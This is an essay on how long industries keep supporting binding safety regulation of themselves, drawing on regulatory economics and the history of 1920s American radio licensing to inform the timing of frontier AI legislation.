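# How long industries go on supporting safety regulation of themselves, and what this means for the timing of frontier AI law

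## What counts as a window of industry support, and when has it closed?

Industries sometimes ask government for binding safety rules on their own products, and some later oppose those rules or work to weaken them. American radio broadcasters backed federal control of the airwaves in the 1920s. The aviation industry has for decades supported safety certification, the official approval a product needs before anyone may sell or use it. Chemical makers asked for stronger laws and later tried to loosen them. The question of how long industry support lasts now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate committee to regulate such models. By 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), AI companies were asking the US government for relief from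 regulation and offering voluntary cooperation in exchange.

If an industry supports safety regulation of itself for only a few years, a legislature that waits for better evidence may have to pass its law over the objections of firms that once asked for it. Waiting is less risky if support lasts for decades. To find out which is closer to the truth, we have to decide what counts as support and how to tell when it ended. A company that asked for federal rules in one year and for relief from state rules in another may have changed its mind or held the same position all along.

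A window of industry support is the period in which an industry's leading firms or its main trade association publicly back binding rules on their own products. Voluntary commitments do not count. Self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, counts only where the law obliges firms to obey them. The support has to be public because nobody can date a private assurance. Support for rules on other industries, such as a carmaker backing tighter rules for oil refineries, does not count. Support counts whatever the motive, whether a firm fears accidents or expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

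### Industry support and Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists already use the word "window" for something other than a period of industry support. In 1984 John Kingdon, who had studied how health and transport issues came to the US government's attention, published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His theory, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, separates three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that people inside and outside government develop, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is an often brief chance to join the three. Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists crises, accidents and the work of "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a proposal until an opportunity arises, among the things that open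 a window. For example, a factory explosion can turn a neglected hazard into a recognised problem. If somebody has already drafted a workable bill, and an election has just brought in a sympathetic majority, the legislature may act within months.

Many policy windows open, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most close before anyone can use them. Advocates who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon puts it (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). According to the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a policy window closes when the problem seems fixed, people stop expecting progress, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single proposal emerges. Its list does not include an industry's change of mind, so a policy window is a period when a legislature is able and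 willing to act on an issue, whether or not the industry agrees.

Kingdon's theory dealt mainly with how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars extended it to the passing of laws. Signé describes a version by Herweg and colleagues that splits the window in two. An "agenda window" produces a proposal, and politicians bargain over whether to adopt it during a "decision window". The decision window matters more for the timing of statutes, because a veto or a shortage of votes can stop a proposal that everyone was willing to discuss.

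The window of support and the policy window can be open at different times. Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 against the wishes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade body for technology companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing on 4 March and on 7 May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

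Pressure on Congress for a law that year also came from outside the industry. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate. Citing that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts, they asked for mandatory standards set by government rather than by the companies. The week before, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely route to action that year. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had arrived before the politics were settled. The reverse mismatch also happens, when an industry asks for rules but no legislature is ready to act.

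Writers on AI also use "window" to mean the period when governments still have the practical power to restrain the technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists trends that could remove that power. Researchers keep publishing efficient ways to train models across scattered hardware, companies are racing to automate AI research, and nobody could verify that a dangerous model had been deleted. The paper argues that many of these changes are irreversible, whereas a policy window can reopen after an accident or election. A legislature could therefore have industry support and the votes to pass a law, and still act too late for the law to work.

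### Support for regulation, for a bill, and for pre-emption

A company that announces its support for regulation may mean any of three things. Support in principle commits it to little, since it specifies no duty, regulator or penalty. Support for a particular bill is firmer, because the text sets out who must do what, but a firm that backed the draft may dislike the amended version. The company may also support pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which can even reduce the number of rules that bind it.

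Federal pre-emption can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. A floor sets minimum requirements and, as Duke University (2022) defines it, includes a clause that preserves stricter state laws. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law non-profit, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may not set weaker pollution standards than the federal ones but may set stronger ones, and have done so. A ceiling bars states from setting stricter requirements. A statute's wording does not always determine which applies. Sykes and Vanatko (2019) explain in *Federal Preemption* that the Supreme Court has also found state laws pre-empted because they conflicted with Congress's goal of setting a ceiling.

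CCIA's conduct shows how much these kinds of support can differ. Broadband Breakfast reports that the association wants one national AI standard, and that its chief economist put the federal savings from pre-emption at about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also fought the Connecticut bill. In July 2026 two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The office of one sponsor, Lori Trahan, quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them. That is weak evidence, because CCIA's silence does not mean it opposed the bill. But in none of these cases did CCIA ask for binding rules on its own members' products, and none of them opens a window of support.

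A single bill can also combine all of these matters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A company that praised the draft might want the duties, or might accept them to avoid state laws. The FRONTIER Act is also hard to interpret because its meaning changed between July and November. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, in effect setting a ceiling in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into a floor. A firm that endorsed the first version and fell silent about the second might still favour audits as much as before.

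Only a request for binding duties opens a window, so a call for pre-emption alone does not count. If a firm asks for federal duties and pre-emption together, the window opens, and the demand for pre-emption is recorded separately.

### How a bill becomes a statute, and a statute becomes rules

A request for rules in the United States usually has to get through two procedures. A member of Congress must introduce a bill, and to become a statute it must pass both chambers in identical form. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service, the research office of Congress, notes that overrides rarely succeed.

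Statutes often leave the details to a federal agency, some much more than others. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* gives an example of a narrow delegation, the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set yearly volumes of renewable fuel within strict limits. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual procedure for making rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days. It may then change the proposal before publishing a final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. The final rule has the force of law and, with some exceptions, cannot take effect until at least 30 days after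 publication.

A firm's support can end during either legislation or rulemaking. The firm may welcome a bill in general terms and turn against it when a committee adds penalties. It may also back the statute until it passes and then resist the rule that implements it. It can press for weaker duties in its comments on the proposed rule, or sue, arguing that the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its authority. It can also ask Congress to overturn the rule by a fast-track resolution or to bar the agency from spending money on enforcement. A broad statute leaves more room for this resistance than a narrow one, since a general duty to make safe products costs a firm little until an agency turns it into tests and deadlines.

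### Three clocks

A window opens when a leading firm or the main trade body first publicly asks for binding rules. It closes when that organization opposes such rules or campaigns to weaken them, for example by trying to abolish a duty, exempt most products from it, or strip the regulator of the power to enforce it. An organization that only bargains over details, such as a clearer test method or another year to comply, still supports the law, so the window stays open. Opposing one bill closes the window only if the bill contains the kind of rules the organization had asked for and the organization offers no binding alternative.

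These dates, together with the date of the statute, give three lengths of time:

- Request to statute: how long government takes to turn the request into law.
- Request to reversal: how long the support lasts, which is the length of the window itself.
- Statute to campaign: how long the law stands before a leading firm or the main trade body first tries to weaken it.

An invented industry, the makers of hydrogen heaters for homes, shows how the clocks run.

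| Date | Event | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | After several house fires, the Heater Makers' Association asks Congress for mandatory certification | The window opens; request to statute and request to reversal start |
| June 1992 | The association endorses a bill and asks for a clause that overrides state heater codes | None |
| September 1994 | The president signs the Heater Safety Act | Request to statute stops at 4 years 6 months; statute to campaign starts |
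| March 1996 | The agency's final rule requires yearly factory inspections; the association had argued for one every two years, and accepts the result | None, because this is bargaining |
| September 2001 | The association lobbies Congress to abolish the inspections | The window closes; request to reversal stops at 11 years 6 months, statute to campaign at 7 years |

In this history, request to reversal is 11.5 years, the sum of the other two lengths (4.5 and 7 years). The lengths add up this way whenever one body asks for a law, gets it and is later the first to attack it. If the association had instead turned against certification in March 1993 and Congress had still passed the act in September 1994, request to statute would still be 4.5 years, but request to reversal would be only 3. Statute to campaign could be close to zero, since the association would probably have gone straight from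 fighting the bill to fighting the law. If Congress had never passed a law, only request to reversal would exist.

### Where the measure is uncertain

Companies in an industry seldom all take the same position. If the largest heater maker had broken with the association in January 1997 and lobbied on its own against the inspections, the time from statute to campaign would be 2 years 4 months for that company and still 7 years, ending in 2001, for the association. Both figures would be correct, and a comparison between industries would depend on which one the historian chose. The choice is awkward in AI because the FRONTIER Act would bind only a handful of developers. A body such as CCIA represents a much wider group of technology companies, so its position is weak evidence of what those few developers want.

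Private lobbying is harder to correct for. A firm can praise a bill at a hearing and ask for it to be weakened in an unrecorded meeting. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and build political backing through lobbying and research funding. A company with that much influence could steer lawmakers towards a mild law without ever voicing the opposition that would mark the end of the window. Dates taken from the public record therefore tend to overstate how long support lasted.

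Windows that are still open cause an error in the other direction. If the heater makers had never turned against their law, their support would have lasted at least 36 years 9 months by December 2026, and nobody could say how much longer it would go on. Leaving out such a case, or treating it as if it ended today, would make support look shorter than it is, because the longest windows are the most likely to still be open. The length so far should be reported as a minimum.

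Successful requests are also over-represented in the historical record. When a request leads to a statute, historians and the agency that enforces it have reason to remember who asked. A request that met no policy window may survive only as a press release or a page of testimony, and there must be many of these if Cairney and Zahariadis are right that most windows close unused. Leaving them out makes the time from request to statute look shorter than it usually is. It probably also makes industry support look more lasting, since histories tend to omit industries that asked for rules and changed their minds before Congress could act. With so few industries to compare, one missing request can change the typical figure by years.

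## Why would an industry ask to be regulated?

How long an industry supports a law probably depends on why it asked for the law. A firm that wants a rule because it burdens competitors has reason to defend it for as long as the burden lasts, while a firm that accepts a rule for fear of a worse one may lose interest when the fear passes. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several motives since the early 1970s, and a single company can easily have more than one.

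### Stigler: industries acquire regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry obtains regulation for itself, and the rules work mainly to its advantage. The state can compel people, which no company can do. An industry may want it to use that power in four ways: to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), or fix prices.

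Stigler thought protection from newcomers was usually worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but the existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make studying oil quotas worth the trouble, while the refiners gain a great deal. Small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on competition and regulation.

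Stigler wrote mainly about prices and entry, but his argument extends to safety because a certification requirement is also a barrier to entry. Under his theory, established firms would ask for certification when their own products already pass the test and a newcomer's might not.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can also divide an industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a mandatory product standard raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

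Suppose a standard adds $10 to a small firm's cost per unit and $3 to the dominant firm's, and the price settles $6 higher. The dominant firm then earns $3 more on every unit, even if it sells no more than before. The price rises most when customers have no good alternative. If they can easily stop buying, the price barely rises and the dominant firm has to absorb most of the added $3 itself.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with selling below cost to drive competitors out. A firm that cuts its prices loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas raising rivals' costs is profitable at once, even if every rival survives. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank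 banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. These examples show that large firms had something to gain from the rules, but not that they asked for them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get the rules removed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the closures removed their competition for a day.

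The Baptists give a politician a public reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers provide resources. Yandle thought such alliances worked best where the public already worried about a problem, as it did about alcohol. Safety rules suit these alliances because a campaign group and a large manufacturer can want the same standard for unrelated reasons.

The alliance can also end. Yandle listed changes that might make firms tire of the protection regulation gives them, including new technology, shifts in population and unexpected changes in the price of labour or materials. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, lost interest in its privileges once microwave and satellite links made the markets closed to it more promising than its protected one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory describes a coalition but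 gives no way to identify the bootleggers in it.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Some rules may help every firm in an industry. If customers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, one company's accident drives them away from all the others, and careful companies cannot earn back what they spend on safety. An official certificate lets buyers tell the difference and gives insurers some basis for setting premiums. A firm that wants rules for this reason should want them most just after an accident, and less as customers forget it.

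Legal protection can make regulation more attractive to companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised by government, certify AI developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company asking for it would not open a window of support. However, a compulsory certification law could offer the same protection, and a firm might support it mainly for that reason.

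### One federal law, or a milder one

In 1985 the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian offered an explanation for the first significant federal laws on air pollution. As DeShazo and Freeman (2007) summarise it in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, the car and soft coal industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, so they lobbied for uniform federal standards that would override them. DeShazo and Freeman call this defensive pre-emption, and saw it happening again over climate change. While Congress did nothing, states set targets for renewable energy and limits on emissions from power plants and cars. Industry began to want a federal standard that states could not exceed. Environmentalists also turned to Congress, because state action fell short of what they wanted. DeShazo and Freeman expected a federal law with tradable emission permits soon. The House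 passed such a bill in 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

The history of the early laws is disputed. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says the car industry opposed any programme likely to raise costs and called for more research before Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Act of 1965. Both accounts could be true if carmakers preferred no law at all, but preferred one federal law to many state ones. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that the states played the main role. Older, heavily developed states were already moving to regulate and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed competitors.

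A firm may fear a court, an agency or the next Congress as well as state law. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal non-profit, argued that industry is "better motivated by fear than science". It said the science of global warming had long justified a federal law, but companies had no reason to think they would be worse off without one until the Supreme Court ruled for Massachusetts in a major climate case.

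A firm that accepts a milder outcome can misjudge what it is giving up. In Hardcore Software, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky cites AT&T, which in 1982 agreed to give up its local telephone companies rather than risk a worse outcome at trial. It kept long-distance calls, which it thought were the future, and lost its chance to lead in wireless. Sinofsky suspects that AI companies asking for rules are overconfident in the same way.

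### When support pays

Most of these motives fit into one condition. A firm backs a bill when the bill's cost, less any gain from burdening rivals, is lower than the expected cost of the harsher law it fears:

C − G < p × H

C is the bill's cost to the firm, G is the firm's gain against rivals, H is the cost of the harsher law, and p is the firm's estimate of the chance that the harsher law passes if the bill fails. The figures below are invented. The bill costs 10 and the harsher law 40, in any unit of money.

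| Gain against rivals (G) | Chance of harsher law (p) | Net cost of the bill (C − G) | Expected cost of harsher law (p × H) | Does the firm back the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 20% | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | 6 | 4 | No |

Without any gain against rivals, the firm backs the bill only if it puts the chance above 25% (10 divided by 40). If its estimate falls from 30% to 20%, perhaps after an election, it stops backing the bill, although neither the bill nor the danger has changed. A gain of 4 lowers the threshold to 15%, so the firm still backs the bill at 20%. Gains from customers' trust or cheaper insurance have the same effect as G.

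The condition assumes that passing the bill removes the threat. Suppose instead that the firm sees a 30% chance of the harsher law without the bill, and a 10% chance that the harsher law later replaces the bill if it passes. If the bill gives the firm no advantage over rivals, it expects to pay 13 if the bill passes (90% of 10 plus 10% of 40) and 12 if it fails, so it opposes the bill. A clause that rules out later, stricter laws would reduce the expected cost to 10 and win the firm's support. This is one reason companies so often ask for federal duties and a federal ceiling together.

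Real companies will depart from this arithmetic. A cautious company may accept a higher expected cost in exchange for certainty, and so back the bill at a lower chance than the arithmetic requires. Companies may also cynically praise a bill they expect to fail, since they risk little by doing so.

### Telling belief from self-interest

The simplest motive is that executives think the product is dangerous. They may be willing to pay for precautions but unable to afford them unless a binding rule makes competitors take them too. If executives value the accidents a bill would prevent at 12 and the bill would cost the firm 10, they will back it even when they face no threat of a harsher law.

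A firm that sincerely wants regulation and one that doesn't can make the same speech to a committee, but they should differ in what they ask for and in what would change their minds.

| Motive | What the firm should ask for | What should end its support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out entrants | Tests that its existing products already pass | Newcomers pass easily, or the test blocks its own new products |
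| Raising rivals' costs | Duties that cost rivals more | Rivals learn to comply as cheaply |
| Restoring trust | Visible official approval | Customers and insurers stop worrying |
| Replacing state laws | A federal ceiling | States stop legislating |
| Avoiding a harsher law | The mildest text that settles the matter | The threat recedes |
| Belief in the danger | Effective duties, enforced on itself as well | Evidence that the product is safe |

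A firm gives the strongest evidence that it believes in a safety rule when it supports one that costs it more than its rivals and faces no threat of anything worse. Such cases are likely to be rare. Obeying a rule before it becomes law is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that fears accidents will spend on safety early, which makes compliance cheap for it and gives it an advantage once the rule binds everyone. To outsiders, it then looks like a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs, and it may have both motives. Internal memos about competitors' compliance costs would be better evidence of motive than testimony.

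### Kennard's test on a climate bill

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, looked for the rivalry motive behind support for the 2009 House bill on tradable emission permits. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, belonged to the business group whose draft became the model for the bill. Noranda, one of its main American competitors, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter relied on a utility that generated almost all its electricity from coal.

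Kennard first built a model in which two firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker and then compete for sales. Regulation raises both firms' unit costs, but raises the better-prepared firm's by less. That firm's profit rises only if its unit cost increases by less than half as much as its competitor's. For example, in a market where each firm earns 11.1 without regulation, a rule that adds 1 to one firm's unit cost and 0.25 to the other's changes their profits to about 7.6 and 12.3. If the better-prepared firm's unit cost rose by 0.67 instead, its profit would fall to 10.4, and both firms would oppose the rule.

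Firms are less likely to support a rule that does not cover their foreign competitors. If one foreign firm competes with two domestic ones, the better-prepared domestic firm will support the rule only if its costs rise by less than a third as much as its domestic rival's. Support also depends on the policymaker's own interest in regulation. As that interest falls to zero, so do the contributions of the firm that favours regulation, while the opposing firm keeps paying to prevent it.

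Kennard's statistical test began with 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. Kennard estimated the bill's cost to each firm's competitors from the share of them located in areas that relied heavily on coal power or held coal reserves. Missing data cut the two analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average, a firm was about 70% more likely than usual to lobby for the bill. The firm's own location in a coal-dependent area made little difference.

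These are correlations, and a company's postcode only roughly indicates its costs. The result still fits the rivalry motive better than the simple rule that firms support laws that cost them little. It covers one bill at one moment, so it cannot show how long such support lasts.

Genovese's *Market responses to global governance* examines a different reason for support, which is that firms can benefit from lenient rules. Major European companies received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008. Genovese argues that international climate agreements can raise such firms' profits when the agreements help keep lax domestic rules in place.

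### Laws that industries did not want

Stigler's claim is much broader than Kennard's, and critics have objected to its breadth. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of his article. If small groups of producers usually defeat the scattered public, it is hard to see why Congress would make a few carmakers pay for cleaner air for everyone.

Stigler admitted that some regulation is plainly "onerous" for the industry, and gave the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as an example. He called such cases exceptional and held that the same theory explained them. The theory does explain cases where one organised group defeats another. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. The theory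 is less good at explaining cases where the winners are unorganised members of the public.

Stigler's own statistical evidence was also modest. He examined when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, and expected larger and more urban occupations to be licensed sooner. The nine statistically significant results matched his prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he conceded that they were "not robust".

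Later writers have mostly narrowed the theory instead of discarding it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the two are now synonymous. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts in his title that interest-group politics thrives, but adds that industry "often comes second". In Peltzman's version, as Conversable Economist reports it, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition.

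On that view, an industry can come to like a law it once fought. Kennard describes how Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the requirement was harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

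## Why did American broadcasters back federal control of the airwaves in the 1920s?

A radio station broadcasts on a particular frequency, and a receiver tuned to that frequency picks up every station using it whose signal is strong enough. When two stations in the same city use the same frequency, or nearly the same one, listeners hear both at once, mixed with squeals and whistles. Engineers call this interference. A broadcaster cannot fix it alone, because better equipment does not keep others off the frequency and more power only spreads the interference further.

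American broadcasters in the 1920s asked for compulsory licensing, even of their own stations, because they wanted rules that would bind their competitors. They were protecting their signals rather than the public's safety, so radio is an imperfect guide to safety law. Still, they got the licensing they asked for, and one of the largest broadcasters later fought the regulator in court.

### A law written for ships

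The Radio Act of 1912 dealt mainly with messages between ships and the shore. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license transmitters but gave him no grounds for refusing anyone. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, compares a licence under the Act to free membership of a club with unlimited use of the airwaves. Unrestricted licensing did little harm while operators sent messages from one point to another. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, when a Westinghouse station in Pittsburgh announced the presidential election results. The country had 36 stations in January 1922 and 576 that December. At first the Department of Commerce put all stations on a single frequency and left them to divide the hours among themselves.

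Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, refused new licences when he had no free frequencies to assign. In February 1923, in a case brought by the Intercity Radio Company, a federal court ruled that he had no right to refuse, because Congress had given him no basis for choosing among applicants. He could still decide which frequency and hours each station used. Hoover went on rationing licences anyway, partly by handling applications very slowly.

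### The four radio conferences

Hoover called a conference on radio every year from 1922 to 1925. The Department of Commerce (1922) named the thirteen members of the first. Most were officials, professors or engineers, and none was listed as representing a broadcasting company. They asked Congress to give the Secretary of Commerce "adequate legal authority" over the opening and running of most stations. They also declared radio a public utility and wanted an absolute ban on direct advertising. The department sent a draft to interested parties, who mostly approved, but the industry was not yet making the request itself.

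In *Radio Gets A Policeman*, Hoover recalled decades later that "the radio world was anxious for regulation" to stop interference. The conference agreed to treat him as umpire until Congress passed a law, whatever his legal powers. The second conference, in March 1923, endorsed giving each station its own frequency where possible. According to Hazlett, large broadcasters such as AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) received the clearer channels in the reassignment that followed, while many non-profit stations did badly.

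When the third conference met in October 1924, manufacturers and dealers in radio equipment owned 196 of the 530 stations. David Sarnoff of RCA was a member of the conference. The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio Adopted by the Third National Radio Conference* (1924) records Hoover's warning that without strict rules the industry "will die of its own confusion". Yet he called the conferences an experiment in industrial self-government and said voluntary rules would go far toward making further legislation unnecessary. The conference widened the band of frequencies for broadcasting and asked Congress for more money to enforce the existing law.

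About 500 people came to the fourth conference, on 9–11 November 1925, including broadcasters, manufacturers, listeners' groups, amateurs and members of Congress. Hoover told them that 578 stations were sharing 89 channels, or six to seven on each, and that more than 175 applicants were waiting. Stations could not divide up the day much further, because a good station cost more than $150,000 to build and often $100,000 a year to run, and running it one day a week cost nearly as much as running it all seven.

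The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' new trade body, now asked for a law. According to the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926), it wanted the Secretary of Commerce to have full authority over licence applications, subject to appeal in the courts. He would judge each applicant by the public's "convenience and necessity", with "due consideration" for existing stations.

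The conference as a whole wanted no new licences until the number of stations fell. It also asked for licences of up to five years, with preference for the holder at renewal, and for "reasonable protection" of capital already invested. One committee said that long licences and a cap on numbers would make a licence as valuable as a franchise, and proposed charging owners up to $5,000 a year for it. The conference's requests fit Stigler's theory that established firms use the state to keep newcomers out. They also fit a simpler explanation, that broadcasters wanted to be heard, since a new station on a full channel would drown out an old one.

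The broadcasters set limits on the federal control they would accept. In 1922 the conference had called radio a public utility, but in 1925 it denied that stations were utilities and opposed any control over their rates. It also rejected censorship and wanted to leave advertising to the industry.

Large firms were also less eager for a law than these resolutions suggest. Rosen (1980) finds in *The Modern Stentors*, a history of early broadcasting, that AT&T, General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA supported Hoover's bills in public but argued that regulation should wait until the industry was economically stable. In private, they concentrated on organising the industry themselves.

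### The Zenith ruling and the months without rules

The umpire system collapsed because Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, challenged it by broadcasting on a frequency that the department had not assigned to it. The government took Zenith to court, and in April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled for the company. The ruling went further than the 1923 decision, denying Hoover any say over frequencies and hours as well as licences. According to Rosen, Zenith's president, Eugene McDonald, planned the violation to force Congress to act. An E. F. McDonald, almost certainly the same man, had sat on the 1925 conference's legislation committee, which asked Congress for a new law.

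Hoover did not appeal, although the two rulings conflicted. He asked the Justice Department for its view, and on 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the Zenith judge. Hoover now had to license every applicant, and no station had to keep to its assigned frequency, power or hours. By December, according to a press report that Hazlett quotes, about seventy-five new stations had gone on the air and about as many existing ones had switched frequencies.

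Hoover also declined to organise a voluntary truce, though nearly all the broadcasters urged him to, and he called no conference in 1926. Hazlett argues that he let the confusion grow to push Congress to legislate. Donovan's opinion explains why Hoover stopped giving orders, but he had never needed legal power to bring broadcasters together, so his refusal supports Hazlett's reading.

Meanwhile a state court found another remedy. When a Chicago station moved close to WGN's frequency, WGN's owner, the *Chicago Tribune*, sued. In November 1926 Judge Francis Wilson held that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first and investing in it. He ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. If other courts had followed the decision, known as *Oak Leaves* after the defendant's station, broadcasters could have gained something close to property rights in their frequencies.

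In December, Congress passed a resolution making stations sign away any claim to own a frequency. The House and Senate had already passed rival bills. The House bill, which RCA and the broadcasters' association preferred, left licensing to the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, while Senator Clarence Dill's bill gave it to an independent commission. Rosen attributes the Senate's choice to opposition to Hoover, a likely candidate for the 1928 Republican presidential nomination. Many small independent stations opposed both bills because they expected to receive poor frequencies.

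President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to grant licences where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase close to the one the association had used. The act also barred foreigners from holding licences and required stations to treat political candidates equally.

### Did the voluntary system delay the law?

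Members of Congress had introduced dozens of radio bills since 1921, and three had passed one chamber without becoming law. Hoover blamed "the very success of the voluntary system". He recalled that congressional committees kept telling him, "It's working all right; why do you bother us?"

The timing supports Hoover's explanation. Bills failed for years while stations mostly kept to their frequencies, and one became law within ten months of the Zenith ruling. But Hoover was defending his own record long afterwards, and he had his own reasons to delay. By his account, until 1924 he wanted more experience before drafting a law, and that year he was still praising self-government to the industry. Rosen blames the large companies for insisting on waiting, and the House and Senate also disagreed over who should hold the power.

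The system was also less voluntary than Hoover's account implies, because much of its success came from his withholding licences that a court had told him to grant. His remark is good evidence that rules which seem to work weaken the case for a statute, but not that they were the main obstacle to one. A Hoover Institution review of a later book by Hazlett goes further, concluding that Hoover needed the successful system to fail and made it fail by giving up his powers after the Zenith ruling.

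### What the established stations received

The commission began by sending stations back to the frequencies that Hoover's department had assigned them. In April 1927 it refused to widen the broadcasting band, saying this would inconvenience listeners whose sets could not receive the extra frequencies. Hazlett finds this unconvincing because nobody would have had to buy a new set. The commission could have moved some stations to the new frequencies instead of closing them, and listeners with old sets could have kept receiving the rest. In July it declined to renew 83 licences. A trade journal had hoped that about four hundred stations would close, so the established broadcasters did not get everything they wanted.

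Established broadcasters still did well under federal control. Other things being equal, the Federal Radio Commission generally favored the station with the longest record of continuous service. It allowed some large stations, mostly network affiliates, to broadcast at up to 50,000 watts, ten times the earlier maximum. None of them paid for their frequencies, which were valuable. When AT&T sold its New York station to RCA for $1 million in 1926, $800,000 of the price was for the channel.

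In 1928 Congress told the commission to divide licences equitably among five regions, because southern members complained that the South had too few. New York, which had many stations, reacted bitterly. The reassignment of frequencies in 1927 and 1928 hurt educational broadcasters most. Nearly all of their stations were allowed to broadcast for only part of the day, which made it hard to build an audience, and many closed. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. Some advocates of educational broadcasting had backed the commission because they hoped for special treatment.

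The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and re-enacted the 1927 law in full.

### When broadcasters began to resist

The first disagreement, over whether broadcasters could own their frequencies, came before there was a regulator. Hoover recalled that many broadcasters wanted ownership, which he thought would create an enormously valuable monopoly. The *Oak Leaves* ruling gave them hope of winning ownership in court, and Hazlett argues that a federal licensing law then mattered less to them. The association nevertheless kept supporting the House bill.

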